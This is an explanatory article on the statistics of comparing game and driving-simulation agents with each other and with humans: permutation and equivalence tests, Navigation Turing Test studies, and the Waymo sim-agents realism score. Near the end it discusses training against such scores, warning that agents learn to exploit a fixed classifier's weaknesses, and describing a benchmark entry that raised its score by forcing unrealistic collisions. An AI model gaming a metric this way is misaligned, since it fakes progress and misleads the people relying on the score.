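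Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points with 80% power takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36. Each run covers 500 tasks, so 36 runs is 18,000 attempts per agent. These figures are for success rates, and behavioural metrics could vary more or less.

Researchers should measure the distance between repeated runs of the same agent before interpreting the distance between two agents. The repeated runs need to include every source of variation that affects the comparison. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists several besides the model, including tool errors, time limits, retry rules and changes in external services. If one agent runs on Monday and another on Friday, a web server that was slow on only one of those days can look like a behavioural difference between the agents.

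### Matched seeds and repeated tests

Playing both agents on the same seeds removes some of this noise. If the seed accounts for half of the variance in a behaviour and affects both agents equally, matching halves the number of episodes needed. The permutation test then has to swap the two agents' names at random within each seed, instead of shuffling all the episodes together. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.063, so at least six pairs are needed to reach the 5% level. Colbert and Saeedi's agents all played the same 40 mazes, but their test pooled the snippets from every maze and so didn't use the matching.

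Testing many differences raises the chance of a false alarm. Twenty agents make 190 pairs, and if all the agents were identical, about 9 or 10 pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides that level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/190, or about 0.00026. A permutation test needs at least 3,799 shuffles to produce a p-value that small, so 2,000 aren't enough.

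The same problem arises when a researcher tries several metrics, snippet lengths or values of α on the same recordings and reports the one that separates the agents best. Patterson and colleagues describe a similar bias in choosing an algorithm's settings: the more settings a researcher tries, the better the best one looks, even if all of them are equally good. They recommend evaluating the chosen setting on new runs. For behavioural metrics, this means choosing the metric on one set of episodes and testing it on another. Setting the kernel width to the median distance in the pooled sample is safe in a permutation test, because the median is the same however the episodes are labelled.

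### How large the difference is

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. If two agents choose an action in 50% and 52% of their episodes, the difference is significant with 10,000 episodes each (p = 0.005). With only 20 episodes each, observed rates of 50% and 70% don't differ significantly (p = 0.20), although the gap is ten times as large.

Reporting the difference with a confidence interval is more informative. If one agent chooses an action in 50% of 388 episodes and another chooses it in 60% of 388 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 17 percentage points. The agents almost certainly differ, but the difference could be trivial or substantial.

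For more complicated metrics, researchers can use the bootstrap. They draw episodes at random with replacement from each agent's recordings, recalculate the metric, repeat this thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This works well for quantities that can be positive or negative, but it is misleading for distances close to zero, because two resampled sets almost never match exactly. The interval will usually exclude zero even if the agents are identical. A permutation test avoids this problem, and the distance between two halves of one agent's recordings is a useful baseline.

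### Showing that two agents are alike

Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that two agents behave the same way, because the test may have had too little data. When Nguyen and colleagues had two board-game agents play each other 200 times, each won about half. That result is compatible with a true win rate from about 43% to 57%.

*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) describes tests that start from the assumption that two agents differ, rather than that they are the same. The researcher first chooses a *margin*, the smallest difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the agents differ by at least that much, and rejecting it is evidence that they are practically equivalent. These tests also avoid a problem with ordinary tests of difference, which would detect a trivial difference between almost any two agents if the sample were large enough.

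The simplest equivalence test uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a large positive difference and one to rule out a large negative difference. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. Suppose two agents each choose a given action in half of their episodes, and the margin is 10 percentage points. With 100 episodes each, the interval is about ±11.6 points, so the researcher can't conclude the agents are equivalent, even though the observed rates are identical. With 388 episodes each, the interval is ±5.9 points, which is within the margin.

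If both agents have a true rate of 50%, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 points requires about 429 episodes per agent. A 5-point margin requires about 1,713. Showing equivalence takes slightly more data than detecting a difference as large as the margin.

Liu and Gandy extend the idea to whole distributions by using MMD as the measure of difference. One of their tests, based on a normal approximation, has more power but can classify agents as equivalent too often when the margin is small. The other uses the bootstrap to estimate how far each sample might be from its true distribution, and agents count as equivalent only if the measured MMD is below the margin by more than that allowance. This test is more conservative and needs more data.

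Choosing a margin is harder for MMD than for a percentage because MMD's units depend on the kernel. Liu and Gandy suggest using the smallest margin at which the test would reach a chosen power. This is convenient, but the margin then depends on how much data the researcher collected rather than how much difference matters. A calibration series gives a more meaningful margin. If a researcher considers a 10% mixture of A and B practically the same as A, they can measure the MMD between the mixture and A (0.057 with the route kernel) and use it as the margin for other agents in the same game.

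## Comparing agents with human players

Researchers cannot mix two people in known proportions to make a calibration series, so they have mostly asked human judges whether an agent plays like a person. Alan Turing proposed a similar test in 1950, in which a judge would try to tell a machine from a person by their answers. By 2009, the BotPrize contest was applying the idea to programs that play the shooter Unreal Tournament. Judges are too slow and expensive to consult after every change to an agent, so researchers also want metrics that could replace them. They therefore use human judgements to test the metrics as well as the agents.

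### The Navigation Turing Test

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) studied how players cross a large map in a commercial 3D game to reach one of 16 targets. They trained two agents with PPO. The "symbolic" agent received a few numbers, such as its position and the target's direction and distance. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image. Both learned to reach the target reliably.

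Sixty people then watched pairs of videos and chose the one more likely to show a human player. Half of them compared a human player with the hybrid agent and picked the human 84% of the time. The other half compared a human player with the symbolic agent and were right 77% of the time. When both groups also saw the two agents side by side, the first group chose the hybrid agent as more human-like 78% of the time and the second group 62%.

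These figures don't fit a single scale of human-likeness. The hybrid agent was slightly easier than the symbolic agent to tell from a person, yet it beat the symbolic agent when judges compared the two directly. On an Elo scale like the one Brown and Young used for preferences, the first two results would predict that judges choose the hybrid agent only 39% of the time. The two groups were different people and saw different videos, which may explain part of the mismatch. Devlin and colleagues also suggest that judgements of an agent may depend on what else the judge has just seen.

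### Classifiers in place of judges

Devlin and colleagues trained six neural networks to do the judges' work. The training data was 100 episodes by four people and 198 episodes by agents, each with a label for who had played it. The networks never saw the judges' choices. They received the recordings in one of four forms:

- the player's position at each moment
- video frames
- a picture of the whole route from above
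- a "bar code", which averages each video frame into a single line of colour and stacks the lines.

The researchers tested the networks on the videos the judges had seen, which came from new players and newly saved versions of the agents. The table gives averages over five trained copies of each network. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Input | Read as | Accuracy, person against agent (12 pairs) | Agreement with judges, agent against agent (8 pairs) | Rank correlation with judges, agent against agent |
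|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Single moments | 0.850 | 0.475 | −0.24 |
| Position | Short sequences | 0.850 | 0.400 | −0.25 |
| Video | Single frames | 0.633 | 0.225 | −0.17 |
| Video | Short sequences | 0.767 | 0.425 | −0.06 |
| Route from above | One image | 0.583 | 0.525 | −0.09 |
| Bar code | One image | 0.717 | 0.475 | −0.10 |

The best networks were good at telling people from agents, but no network could rank the two agents as the judges did. The tests used only twelve and eight pairs, so the exact figures mean little. The networks failed to rank the agents because both agents had the same label in training, which did not teach the networks which one was closer to a person. A classifier can identify an agent from one reliable sign, and that sign can remain while the agent becomes more human-like in every other way. Colbert and Saeedi's distance test did rank the two agents as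 the judges did, but this is only one pair.

In an earlier study, which Devlin and colleagues took as their starting point, de Cothi and others used a classifier in a way that avoids this problem. They trained it to distinguish three kinds of learning agent in a maze, then applied it to people and rats to see which kind they most resembled.

Classifiers can also learn artefacts of recording. The human players had to stop each recording by hand, so their videos ended with one to three seconds of standing still. Devlin and colleagues cut those seconds and hid a computer's name that appeared on screen. Without the cuts, a network could have done well using only the end of each video. Some differences are harder to edit out. The people steered with a mouse, while the agents could turn only by 30, 45 or 90 degrees. If a network recognises those angles, it is detecting a real difference in movement,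 but the difference comes from the controls and not from how the agent chooses its route.

### An agent that judges couldn't pick out

Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, tried to build an agent that would pass the same test. They watched videos of the two earlier agents and noticed that the agents swung the camera wildly, bumped into walls, and sometimes moved too slowly. They then trained a new version of the hybrid agent with a penalty for each of these habits, and gave it 14 actions instead of 8 so that it could make finer turns. These changes required no recordings of people.

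Judges recruited online each compared one of the agents with human players in six pairs of videos. An agent passed if the 95% confidence interval for the median judge's accuracy included 0.50.

| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| New agent, with penalties | 92 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 |

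The improvement is large, but the interval for the new agent looks more precise than it is. A judge who sees six pairs can only score in multiples of 1/6, so the median moves in large steps. Even if every judge had a 57% chance of judging each pair correctly, the median would still be 0.50. Passing also provides weaker evidence than an equivalence test would. Because all 92 judges saw the same six clips of the agent, the result is much stronger evidence about those clips than about the agent's play in general.

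### What the judges looked for

Milani and colleagues sorted 395 of the judges' written explanations by the features they mentioned. Judges mentioned smoothness of movement most often. It made up about 40% of the features they cited when behaviour seemed human and 49% when it didn't. They also often mentioned whether the player seemed to have a goal and whether it responded to its surroundings.

Accurate judges tended to take smooth movement as a sign of a person, while less accurate ones more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected a machine to move perfectly. Experience with video games made no significant difference to accuracy. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since judges were about as sure of their answers for the new agent as for the symbolic one, which they usually identified correctly.

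The question was ambiguous. It asked which video showed movement more like a human's in the real world, but in a sample of 53 judges' explanations, 11 were about how people control a game character, only 2 were clearly about real movement, and 40 could have meant either. One judge objected to a jump that would injure a real person. Another thought that bumping into a wall looked human because players get distracted.

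Jerky turns are easy to see in a clip of 10 or 15 seconds, and the new agent's training specifically discouraged them. But an agent could move smoothly and still take exactly the same route to a target in every episode, which judges could notice only by watching several episodes. A metric based on many recordings could detect this, so a metric that disagrees with human judges isn't always wrong.

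### How driving simulators score realism

Both game studies predate today's agents. Researchers who simulate traffic have a much larger comparison with people, which needs no judges and which they were still using to rank new systems in 2026. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, give entrants about one second of recorded traffic and ask them to simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, with up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The test set has about 44,500 scenes. For each measure, such as speed, the scoring works as follows:

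1. Calculate the road user's speed at every tenth of a second in all 32 simulations.
2. Make a histogram of these speeds, pooled over time.
3. Look up the probability that the histogram gives to each speed in the real recording.
4. Take the geometric mean of those probabilities.

With p̂ⱼ for the histogram of measure j, xₜ for the recorded value at time t, and T for the number of time steps, the result for one road user is

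mⱼ = exp((1/T) · Σ log p̂ⱼ(xₜ)).

With several road users, the geometric mean covers all of them. The scene's score is the weighted sum Σ wⱼmⱼ, and the final score is the average over scenes. (The formula printed in the paper also divides by the number of measures, but the published scores don't.)

The score m is closely related to KL divergence. If P is the recorded distribution of speeds and Q is the simulated one, then m = exp(−H(P) − KL(P‖Q)), where H(P) is the entropy of the recording. Suppose a recorded car drives slowly 75% of the time and fast 25% of the time. A simulator with the same shares scores 0.570, not 1, because the recorded speed itself varies. As usual with KL, a small difference in the shares barely changes the score, so a simulator that drives slowly 70% of the time still scores 0.566, while one that does so half the time scores 0.500.

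Pooling over time means that a simulated car doesn't have to brake at exactly the recorded moment. It also discards the order of events, as state-visit counts do.

### Weights and results

*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) and *SHRED* (Fauth, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) list the weights for 2025. The last column of the table shows what each measure would require from another simulator.

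| Measure | Weight | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and acceleration | 0.05 each | Positions over time |
| Turning speed and turning acceleration | 0.05 each | Headings over time |
| Distance to the nearest object | 0.10 | Positions and sizes of objects |
| Time to collision | 0.10 | The same, and a rule for who is following whom |
| Collision | 0.25 | Shapes of objects |
| Distance to the road edge | 0.05 | A map of the road |
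| Leaving the road | 0.25 | A map of the road |
| Running a red light | 0.05 | Traffic lights |

Collisions and leaving the road make up half the score. In 2023, each counted twice as much as any other measure, and there was no measure for traffic lights. That year, agents that moved at random scored 0.155, agents that kept a constant speed and direction scored 0.287, and the best entry scored 0.645. An exact copy of the recording scored 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit.

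Scores under the 2025 rules are not comparable with these. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865 for its own simulator and 0.7857 for RLFTSim. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports 0.7855 for SMART-R1 and 0.7145 for its own model, which gives users more control over the simulated drivers. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.7867 for its own system, which is enough to put it above AutoWorld. The higher figure is probably due to the paper's assumption of a perfect traffic-light score for every model it compares.

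The standard error of such scores is about 0.0003, so the leading systems are hard to tell apart. The score also changes little when an agent makes moderate errors in any one kind of movement. In the example above, driving slowly 70% of the time instead of 75% lowers the speed measure by 0.0035. That measure has a weight of 0.05, so the total falls by less than 0.0002.

### Using the score elsewhere

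The procedure can compare very different simulators on the same recorded scenes. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) applies it to SUMO, which moves vehicles by fixed rules, and reports a score of 0.653 under the 2024 rules.

Speed, acceleration, turning and distance to the nearest object would also make sense in most games where characters move through space. In the navigation game, distance to the nearest wall could replace distance to the road edge. Each game would need its own histogram bins, because a running character and a car move at different speeds. Chess and Hanabi have no counterpart to these measures, but the same formula could score other quantities, such as how often a Hanabi player gives hints. The simulator must also be able to start from situations that people faced.

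Scores for how closely agents match human behaviour are not directly comparable between games, because the highest possible score depends on how much human behaviour varies. Dividing each score by what an exact copy of human behaviour would score helps correct for this. In 2023, the best entry scored 0.445 for speed and 0.535 for turning speed, which were 79% and 95% of the exact copy's scores. There was therefore much more room to improve on speed than on turning speed, which is less clear from the raw scores.

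### Which people?

Because people differ, an agent can match a group of players without resembling any of them. Suppose that 60% of players in the grid game always take Top's route and 40% always take Left's. An agent that chooses between the routes at random with those probabilities matches the group's route frequencies exactly, but it switches routes between episodes, which no player does. Detecting this difference takes several episodes from each player. The playstyle metric's success at identifying individual drivers suggests that such personal habits can be measured.

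Waymo's *Sim Agents* page explains that each recorded opening has only one real future, so the recordings can't show whether the same driver would have acted differently another time.

Averaging over scenes creates a further problem, because the score averages probabilities rather than their logarithms. If the score covered only the choice of route in the grid, with one player per scene, an agent that matched the group would average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. An agent that always took Top's route would average 0.60, although it never does what 40% of the players do. This effect is smaller in scenes with several road users, because the geometric mean drops sharply if any of them is given a very low probability. In practice, variety often helps. Montali and colleagues found that one model scored 11% higher with 32 different futures than with 32 copies of the same one.

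The choice of human players also affects the comparison. All seven human players in the Navigation Turing Test knew the map well, and only three appeared in the test videos. A classifier trained on such players might score a beginner who got lost as less human than a competent agent. A fairer standard would compare the agent's distance from individual players with the players' distances from one another. If the agent is no further from them than they are from each other, it is as human-like as the metric can measure. Estimating the distances between players reliably takes far more than three people.

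### Training against the score

Once a metric for human-likeness exists, developers can train agents to do well on it. Ahmadi and colleagues did this with the Waymo score, rewarding each simulation according to how much its group's score would drop without it. On the validation scenes, the score rose from 0.7804 to 0.7830, while the average distance between the recorded paths and the closest simulation grew slightly, from 1.302 to 1.315 metres. The larger distance doesn't necessarily mean less realism, since a realistic driver may take a different path from the recorded one. But Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that scores may be levelling off partly because the metric is inadequate, rather than because simulators are nearly perfect.

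Fauth and colleagues found a clearer example in a related Waymo contest, in which entrants also have to place the road users. Many collisions in the recordings are probably errors by the object-detection software, which sometimes reports a pedestrian inside a car. These false collisions are more common in scenes with many pedestrians, so the researchers made every second pedestrian collide with something whenever a scene had more than four pedestrians. This made the simulated pedestrians less like real ones, but the traffic matched the recorded data better and the score rose from 0.616 to 0.624. A copy of the recordings would score 0.692.

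Errors of this kind can also penalise good driving. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites an analysis in which behaviour identical to the human recordings, except that it never collided or left the road, scored 0.72, while reproducing the recorded frequency of collisions gave 0.82. Some collisions are real, however, and Montali and colleagues point out that a simulator without distracted drivers isn't realistic.

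An agent can score higher than another on human-likeness but perform worse, even when neither was trained on that score. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared a model that imitated 52 days of human driving with agents that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. The imitator had the higher realism score, 0.755 against 0.725, but it crashed more often and completed fewer trips.

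Devlin and colleagues advise against using their classifiers as a reward, because an agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier's weaknesses. Measures not used in training provide a better check. For example, *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) reports rates of collisions, leaving the road and traffic violations for every moving road user, whereas the Waymo score covers only a selection of them. Fauth and colleagues' forced collisions would be obvious in these rates.
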